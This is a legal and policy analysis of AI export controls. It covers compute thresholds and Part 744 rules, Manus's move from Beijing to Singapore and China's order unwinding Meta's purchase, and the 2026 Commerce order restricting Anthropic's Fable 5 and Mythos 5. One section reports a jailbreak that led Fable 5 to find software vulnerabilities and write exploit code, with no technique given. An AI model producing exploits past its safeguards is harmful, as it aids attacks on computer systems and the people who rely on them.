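Companies such as Nvidia opposed the January rule mainly because it limited chip sales. The control on weights raised different questions, and someone could reasonably support it while opposing the chip quotas.

The case for the control rests on BIS's concerns about theft and diversion. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, including bribing employees. A license requirement lets the government refuse a recipient that is likely to pass the weights on. It does less to prevent theft, because someone stealing weights does not apply for a license. AIA's security standards partly filled this gap abroad, but they did not protect copies of the same weights in California.

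Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter because a developer can measure compute and estimate it before training starts. But they do not think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take. ECCN 4E091 came close to doing that, because exceeding its compute threshold triggered a license requirement without any test of the model.

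A week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the critics a good example by publishing the weights of R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek trained the underlying model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule's formula, that training took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

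R1 would not have raised the threshold either, because DeepSeek had published an efficient method, so matching R1 would take few operations. An inefficient closed model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations could have needed a license even if it was no better than a model anyone could download. BIS could have replied that closed developers would adopt DeepSeek's methods and stay ahead by using far more computation. This is plausible, but the control would then protect only the lead that closed models had at a given time, and the government would have to keep adjusting the threshold as that lead changed.

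A compute threshold is useful to a government that wants to stop a training run partway, an advantage critics tend to overlook. Tests of a half-trained model may reveal little about what the finished model will do, but the developer always knows how many operations it has used. The January rule ignored planned training and did not make use of this advantage.

The complaint about allies has a basis in the rule's text, but the burden on them came mostly from the chip quotas. The rule's 18 partners included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. A bank in Berlin could have received a covered model for its own secure servers under AIA, while a bank in Warsaw would have needed a license, which BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of denial. However, few developers of closed models give customers the weights, and the Warsaw bank could still have used the model over the internet or from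 an American company's data center in Poland. A control on weights alone would probably have met with much less resistance.

### Controls that depend on use and user

With 4E091 gone, the main remaining limits on exporting private weights are in Part 744 of the EAR. Its rules depend on what an item is for and who receives it, and many apply even to EAR99 items. The table shows how the most relevant ones would affect a US developer that trains its own commercial model in Norway.

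| Section | What needs a license | Effect on the run in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Exports for work on nuclear weapons, certain missiles, or chemical or biological weapons | None, unless the model is for such work |
| 744.6 | Support by US persons for such weapons, or for military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries | None, unless the model is for such work |
| 744.11 | Exports involving companies and people on the Entity List, a US blacklist | Only if a partner or the cluster's owner is on it |
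| 744.21 and 744.22 | Exports for the military or military intelligence of certain countries | None |
| 744.23 | Exports for supercomputers and advanced chip plants in arms-embargoed countries | None |
| 744.24 | Advanced chips for data centers that supply much computing power to companies from those countries or Macau | Only through the data center's other customers |

Most of these rules require "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly likely. The weapons rules depend on intended use, not capability. A developer may know that its model could help someone design a biological weapon without knowing that a recipient will use it for that. BIS can remove the uncertainty with an is-informed letter, as it did under Part 744 against Anthropic in June 2026.

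Section 744.24, the newest of these rules, could affect a developer that rents its cluster. It applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s. Morrison Foerster reports that it also covers chips whose use changes after delivery. A Norwegian provider that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to further American chips. A US developer in the middle of a training run there would have good reason to ask who the provider's other customers are.

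### American engineers abroad

Section 744.6 covers people as well as goods. A US person needs a license to "support" one of the listed uses, which includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist it. The rule applies anywhere in the world, even if no American technology is involved. An American engineer working in Oslo would therefore need a license to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, but not to train a commercial chatbot.

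BIS applied these rules to AI training in a policy statement issued on the day it withdrew the January rule. Its warnings cover companies that supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will train models for a company headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. They also cover providers that already have the chips and begin such work, and US persons who help with it. All of them need a license if they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement explains existing rules and adds none, and it does not apply to an American company that trains its own commercial model in a friendly country.

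A broader rule on engineers, like the 1996 rule on technical assistance with encryption, might exceed BIS's powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the president regulate what GAO calls "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons", mainly work connected with weapons of mass destruction, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS has interpreted these categories broadly before. In October 2022 it required licenses for Americans who support advanced chip plants in China, reasoning that the chips could help to develop weapons. That argument would be much harder to make for a commercial training run in Norway. BIS would have a stronger legal case if it put the training recipe on the control list, so that engineers needed a license to explain it to a foreign team.

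Guidance from May 2025 also limits a developer's choice of chips. Nextgov reports that it treated the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation of US export controls. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, because BIS believes that Huawei probably had the chips designed or made with American technology and without the necessary license. A developer that trained on Chinese chips in a third country to escape US jurisdiction could therefore still break US law.

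### Remote use and the bill to control it

In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that computing power is a service. As *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains, the agency took a similar view of hosted software. A company can let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting it, as long as they can't download it and don't receive code, a license key or controlled technology. So before November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy, unless one of the rules on weapons or military intelligence applied.

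The November rule requires a license for the chips that go into the data center, which BIS clearly has the power to control. The agency's authority over remote access to those chips is less certain. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a bill on the subject in December 2025, McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) noted that the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address remote access.

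The House had been working on its own version of the Remote Access Security Act since April 2025. It passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to *Remote Access Security Act* from the legislative tracker The Lobby. The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee, which is the last recorded step. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

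The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access as it does for exports, though BIS would still have to write a rule requiring them. The bill's definition of remote access, as summarized in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*, covers access by "a foreign person" through a network connection to an item under US jurisdiction. That wording fits a Chinese company that rents a cluster in Malaysia, but it would not cover American engineers in California who run their own company's training on a cluster in Norway. It could apply if the developer gave the run to a subsidiary incorporated in Norway or to engineers in California on work visas, because the EAR treat both as foreign persons.

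A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would help the government find out about remote use. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that two House members introduced the bill in June and that it would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. An American developer continuing its own training run abroad would not fit that description, and a provider would have little reason to report a paying customer that had broken no export rule.

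## Manus's move from Beijing to Singapore, 2025–2026

Manus, a start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore in the summer of 2025, is the closest real case of an AI developer leaving a country that controls technology exports. Its agent, also called Manus, is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web and writing reports. The Chinese government did not stop the move, but in April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to give up its purchase of Manus.

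### Out of China in one summer

Manus grew out of Beijing Butterfly Effect, a company established in April 2022. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed in about 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. The founders therefore had a foreign company about two years before they needed it.

Manus launched in March 2025. In April or May, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. US rules had restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and the Treasury Department began to examine whether the deal broke them. Moving to Singapore eased that pressure. The move could also have helped Manus get advanced Nvidia chips, according to Gordon's *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Manus thus seems to have left China mainly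 because of American restrictions rather than Chinese ones.

According to CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm JT&N, Manus decided in June 2025 to move its headquarters while its core business was still in China, then transferred key staff and technology abroad in steps until its Chinese companies had only minor business left. By July the team was in Singapore, and the company treated employees who stayed behind as having resigned, according to Caixin's *Meta's Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026). All three founders moved too. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

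### The sale and the summons to Beijing

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies did not disclose a price, but most press estimates were between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China.

On January 8, 2026, a spokesman for the Chinese Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The Financial Times reported that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export license to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell itself to Meta.

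By March, the authorities had summoned two founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing*. The Financial Times reported a ban, while the Wall Street Journal said officials had advised them not to leave for the time being. The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry said they were not aware of the matter, and Chambers found no official announcement confirming the restriction.

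### Whether the move needed an export license

Whether Manus needed a license depended on what it had moved and whether China's catalogue of restricted technologies covered it.

Cui Fan, the trade expert who had commented on the TikTok sale in 2020, argued on his blog that Manus might have broken the law. Geopolitechs' *Expert Close to MOFCOM* translates his post. Cui wrote that regulators should ask which technologies had left Chinese companies or individuals, when and how. He considered the sale by one foreign company to another irrelevant. Manus's engineers had done their early work in China, and he thought the catalogue's entry on recommendation technology might cover some of it. That entry includes methods for learning users' preferences through continuous training.

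Some Chinese lawyers took a similar view. According to an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with its article, Jason Jia of the law firm Zhong Lun thought that Manus used restricted techniques for learning preferences. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners thought the catalogue might cover Manus's own software even though the company had no foundation model, the large general-purpose model that an agent runs on.

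The American law firm Morgan Lewis disagreed in *The Manus Decision* (2026), which points out that the catalogue had no specific entry for agents, large language models or generative AI. It argues that the recommendation entry does not fit software that plans a task and chooses tools to complete it. Chambers adds that the entries on speech and AI interfaces cover only technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Manus had built its agent for overseas markets, so those entries were unlikely to apply.

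The case against a license seems stronger. An agent may well learn what its user likes, but that is a minor part of what it does. Cui's argument would be more convincing if Manus had transferred a separate preference-learning system, but the public record doesn't show whether it had one.

It is also unclear how the rules treat knowledge that engineers carry in their heads. Before the government's decision, the Chinese law firm Dacheng asked in *China's Regulatory Toolkit for Meta's Acquisition of Manus* whether "accumulated engineering experience" had gone abroad with the team. Cui wanted China to adopt rules on deemed exports and reexports like those of the United States, which suggests he thought the existing law left gaps.

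Officials never said publicly whether Manus needed an export license. Chambers identified no public finding that Manus had exported restricted technology, or even that the export rules applied to it.

### An order under a different law

On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, published a one-sentence decision prohibiting the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and requiring the parties to undo it. The office that reviews foreign investment for national security risks made the decision. The decision gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

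Many lawyers had expected the government to use export controls. Dacheng had called them one of the most practical options and warned that a security review might face "technical constraints" because Meta did not appear to be buying a company in mainland China.

Chambers offers a plausible explanation of how the agency got around that problem. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in the country "directly or indirectly". The agency referred to a project rather than to the Singapore company, so it could treat the work in Beijing, the move and the sale as parts of one process. CTILS also describes the move and the sale as connected steps that regulators may review together.

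A security review had several advantages for the government. Officials only had to decide that the investment might affect national security, without matching Manus's software to an entry in the catalogue. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains that export controls would not have let officials reverse the sale, while an antitrust case would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation. A security review decision also cannot be appealed to a court or a higher agency.

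The power applies only to foreign investment. If Manus had moved to Singapore and never accepted foreign money, there would have been no investment to prohibit. A developer that moved a training run to its own data center abroad could be in the same position. But large clusters are expensive, and the developer might need foreign investors to pay for one. Morgan Lewis warns that even a minority stake can come under review if it gives the investor material influence over the company's technology or operations.

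### How Beijing could enforce the order

Meta and Manus were both outside China, so the Chinese government needed a way to make them comply. Morgan Lewis argues that the government's leverage depends on the parties' remaining ties to China, such as the buyer's business there, the founders' families, and any staff or data the company left behind.

Those ties were substantial. Dacheng reports that Meta earned $18.35 billion from China in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue and several times what it reportedly paid for Manus. Two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta maintained the deal was legal but did not contest the order. A buyer with no Chinese business and founders with no relatives in China would have had much less to lose by refusing to comply.

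Separating the companies took about four months. At the beginning of June, Meta cut Manus and its staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. On August 11, Manus told users that it would become independent again and that on August 24 it would delete some of their data from the period under Meta. By early September, Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

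The published order did not require Manus to return to China. It required the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment, when the team had already been in Singapore for months. In August, AFP's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2B Deal* (2026) still described the company as based in Singapore.

### Differences from a frontier training run

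Manus was much easier to move than a large training run. It built its agent on other companies' models, and Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* recounts a debate over whether the product was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of existing tools. The company had to move about a hundred people and its own code, but it had no half-trained frontier model to transfer and didn't need a cluster in Singapore large enough to continue training one.

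The Chinese government also had little reason to watch Manus before it left. State media had praised the company, and nobody had ordered it to stop its work. A developer under a stop order would attract attention immediately, and officials could prevent its engineers from traveling. Manus's quick departure is therefore better evidence of how fast a small software company can move than of how fast a frontier developer could leave against its government's wishes.

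### New limits on money and people

Over the following months, the Chinese government tightened its control over AI companies' funding, staff and foreign operations. In late April, Bloomberg reported that the government was considering whether to make AI companies get approval before accepting American investment. Sinolytics' *No more middle ground* cites media reports that officials had informally advised Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to take foreign money without clearance.

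Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, cites a Bloomberg report that leading AI researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval to travel abroad. DeepSeek had reportedly asked some employees to hand over their passports. These limits could delay a training run more than a control on files, because they keep engineers from joining a team abroad regardless of what the catalogue covers. Engineers could still work remotely from China, but they would remain within the government's reach.

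New rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1. They provide for national security reviews of investments abroad and prohibit companies from transferring restricted technology through training or by sending staff across borders, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The rules address the way Manus left more directly than the earlier ones did. But the ban on transfers covers only restricted technology, and it was unresolved whether Manus's technology was restricted. Adding large models and agents to the catalogue, as the ministries proposed in October, would make that question easier to answer.

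Since September 15, the authorities have also had a clearer legal basis for exit bans. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the state newspaper China Daily as reporting that the bans can apply to people suspected of breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". If suspicion is enough, officials could keep an engineer in China while they investigate whether a planned move needs a license, without first proving that anyone had exported anything.

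Companies and their advisers have responded cautiously but have not given up on moving abroad. China Money Network's *China's New Outbound Investment Regulations and Their Impact on Singapore* (2026) reports that Ellen Cheng, a Chinese entrepreneur in Singapore, said founders still saw the city as a good base for reaching global markets but were mindful of China's rules on exporting talent and data. Liu Tingting of the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected a temporary slowdown in outbound investment in AI and robotics.

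Moving may also have become less useful for attracting American investors. Morgan Lewis argues that US regulators have more reason to treat relocated companies as Chinese because Beijing showed it could still control Manus. Gordon suggests that founders may instead set up abroad from the start. A company that did all its research in Singapore would have no technology developed in China to export, although founders who were Chinese citizens could still face an exit ban if they visited China.

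## The June 2026 US export order to Anthropic and what followed

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before it gave any foreign person its two newest models. It was the first time the United States enforced an export control on an AI model. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, before any court could rule on it. The government still has this power and could use it again to keep a training run in the country.

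### How an is-informed letter works

An exporter normally decides for itself whether it needs a license. It checks the control list, the destination and the recipient, and under most of the rules in Part 744 it needs a license only if it knows of a forbidden use. The government can instead make that decision by sending one company an is-informed letter, which states that certain exports now need a license. The company can then no longer say that it didn't know of the risk.

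According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. A letter can therefore cover private model weights even though they are EAR99, meaning they are subject to the EAR but not on the control list.

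Commerce had used such letters for years, mostly for hardware. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sent them to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers. The government does not publish the letters, but broader public restrictions have often followed them. Nvidia received one in 2025 about exports to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

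Commerce can also impose a license requirement through an is-informed letter without other departments' approval. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that then applies for a license may have to satisfy four departments, because State, Defense and Energy also review applications. It is quicker to persuade Commerce to change the letter, as Anthropic did.

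### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get an individual license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic employees on work visas in California as well as customers in London. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick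 threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Besides section 744.22, Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power.

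The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

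### The partial release and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday and talked with the government almost daily to seek a settlement. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organizations at over 100, all of them US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick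 reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He kept the other requirements "in effect until further notice" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*), so Fable 5 stayed offline.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for government research. It presented these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say it may collect data on users' citizenship. If Anthropic builds a working nationality check, a future order of the same kind might cut off only foreign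 users.

### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House official responsible for AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Lutnick gave a related reason in his letter, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the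 models. Gizmodo mentions reports of an earlier worry that China-linked entities had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. It still trained a new safety filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

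Anthropic's case on the technical question is better documented than the government's. It named the models it tested, and it says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government may have relied on intelligence it couldn't publish. Kessler testified that Commerce acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, but he did not describe the evaluation.

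The accounts conflict less on whether Anthropic had a chance to act first. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That fits Sacks's description of a refusal, though Anthropic may have refused because it thought the evidence was weak.

### Anthropic's foreign researchers

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days and to Fable 5 for 18 under the June 12 letter. For the last four of those days they could use Mythos but not Fable, although the two share an underlying model and Fable has the stronger safeguards. Commerce seems to have written the June 26 letter around named products without considering how much they had in common.

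Neither of Anthropic's statements gives the number of employees affected or describes what work stopped. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI laboratories at up to 70 percent and conclude that such a ban shuts most of a laboratory's engineers out of its own best model. This conclusion is too strong, because the figure is a maximum for the industry and includes naturalized citizens and green card holders, whom the order did not cover. The share of Anthropic's technical staff covered by the order could be much lower.

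Anthropic nevertheless trained and tested the new filter within those 18 days, so it had enough people with access to repair the safeguards. This is weak evidence that a large training run could continue under similar restrictions, because a filter is a separate, smaller system, and whichever qualified engineers are citizens can do a short repair. Keeping a large run going for months would depend on particular people who know its code.

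### Weights, answers and hosted access

Lutnick's letter restricted "the Mythos or Fable models" without saying whether that meant the models' weights, their answers, or their use over the internet. Lawyers have assessed these separately because export law covers some of them much more clearly than others.

Weights are the easiest case for export controls because a company can send them abroad as a file. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when it runs a model for customers, so a control on weights alone would have changed nothing for ordinary users and would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the files directly.

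Use over the internet is the hardest to treat as an export. A customer types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model, and text comes back. Mayer Brown points out that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use as a service, are still on the agency's website. That the House voted for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS did not already have power over such use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover mere use.

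Commerce could have answered by pointing to "distillation", in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving access comes close to giving away the model. Harvard Law Review counters that an expert can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from its object code, with great effort, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly. Distillation may be a good reason for Congress to control access, but it does not change how the present regulations define a release.

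Rozenshtein suggests a third theory, that the model's answer is itself the export. An answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as technology if it is information needed to develop or use a controlled item. This theory avoids the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter did not identify any such controlled item, and it banned all foreign use, even for recipes and translations. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend so broad a ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

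According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic also had a possible defense under the exclusion for published material, because the public had such wide access to the software. This defense is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if customers never received the software, Anthropic can hardly claim to have published it. The defense would fail for a private checkpoint that nobody outside the company has used.

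### Two provisions stretched to cover the world

Even if Anthropic was exporting its models, Commerce needed a legal basis for requiring a license, and each provision it cited has a weakness.

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require licenses for all foreign persons, including Canadian programmers and the British government. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing diversion, but knows of no precedent for extending such a finding to every foreign person regardless of country or use. Commerce could argue that text sent to a user in Toronto can reach Moscow within seconds. But by that reasoning, the list of countries would hardly limit the provision for digital items.

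The emerging-technology provision, section 4817, has no such list, but it requires an interagency and public notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed that process, what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

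In his July testimony, Kessler explained that is-informed letters in general do not need the review that licenses do. That may be enough for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not show that Commerce could use section 4817 without the process the House members described.

Harvard Law Review also considered whether the Treasury could have issued a similar order under the emergency powers behind US economic sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

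### The lawsuit that ended with the order

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It was already suing the government over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. It was also preparing to go public, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have endangered those plans.

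Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it in the meantime.

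According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion LegalTech alleged in its complaint that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. The company also argued that the models' answers were informational materials.

Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's own law firm. No judge had ruled on the arguments. Courts rarely decide such questions when the government withdraws an order within weeks, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has a strong reason to negotiate. A developer that received a similar letter today would find legal commentary on both sides but no court ruling to rely on.

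### A letter that names a checkpoint

If the government ordered a California developer to halt a training run and then learned that the company planned to finish it in Norway, Commerce could send the developer a letter worded much like the one Anthropic received. The letter would name the unfinished model and require a license to send it anywhere. The hardest legal questions from June, about whether a customer's conversation with a model is an export, would not arise, because copying a file from California to Norway is an export under the plain words of the regulations.

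The table compares how well an order like Lutnick's fits the regulations in four situations.

| What the developer does | Is it an export? | Main legal objection to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a private checkpoint to its own site in Norway | Yes | Commerce must justify a fear of diversion, or the use of its emerging-technology power |
| Lets a foreign engineer in California work on the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | The weights might be object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover |
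| Gives a foreign user an answer with sensitive technical content | Possibly | The order must identify the controlled item that the answer helps with |
| Lets foreign users send questions to a hosted model | Doubtful | BIS has treated remote use as a service since 2009 |

The objection in the first row could still matter. Section 744.22 is about diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a secure American-owned data center in Norway is an unlikely channel for it. Commerce would probably argue that every additional copy abroad gives spies another chance to steal the weights. Commerce would also have less evidence of danger than it had against Mythos, because nobody can fully test an unfinished model. It could point to the abilities of the developer's last model and the greater computation planned for the new one. A judge might accept this, but might also suspect that the real purpose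 was to enforce the stop order, which section 744.22 does not address.

Lutnick's letter named two finished products. A letter about a training run in progress would have to cover all past and future checkpoints, and any models derived from them, or the developer could argue that a later checkpoint is a different item. Lutnick's letter also restricted only the models, so a developer bound by the same wording could still send its private training code to Norway and start again from scratch, unless Commerce added the code and the training recipe.

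If a copy is already in Norway, the letter would still cover reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so the developer could not lawfully send the checkpoint to the United Arab Emirates or give it to another Norwegian company. Lutnick's phrase "any 'foreign person' wherever located" might also keep the site's Norwegian engineers from receiving the weights. But the letter would not stop American engineers from continuing to train the copy where it is, because they would not be exporting it.

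A letter requiring a license for an unreleased checkpoint would probably meet less resistance than the one to Anthropic, because it would take nothing away from any user. The June order disrupted the work of customers and allied governments, and within a day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai was marketing a new open model as free of borders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". If the order covered only an unreleased checkpoint, only the developer would have an obvious reason to sue, and the public might never learn of the letter.

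Commerce could also exempt the developer's foreign employees. Its June 26 letter lifted the requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees but kept it for most of the world, so a letter can ban transfers abroad without stopping the developer's domestic work. That would suit a government that wants the developer to keep studying a halted model safely.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

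Developers soon began holding back releases at the government's request. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

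CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had also begun deciding which companies got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

The White House said it finalized the framework on August 1, but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, legal basis or participating companies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on September 1 to obtain this information under the Freedom of Information Act. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked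 which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

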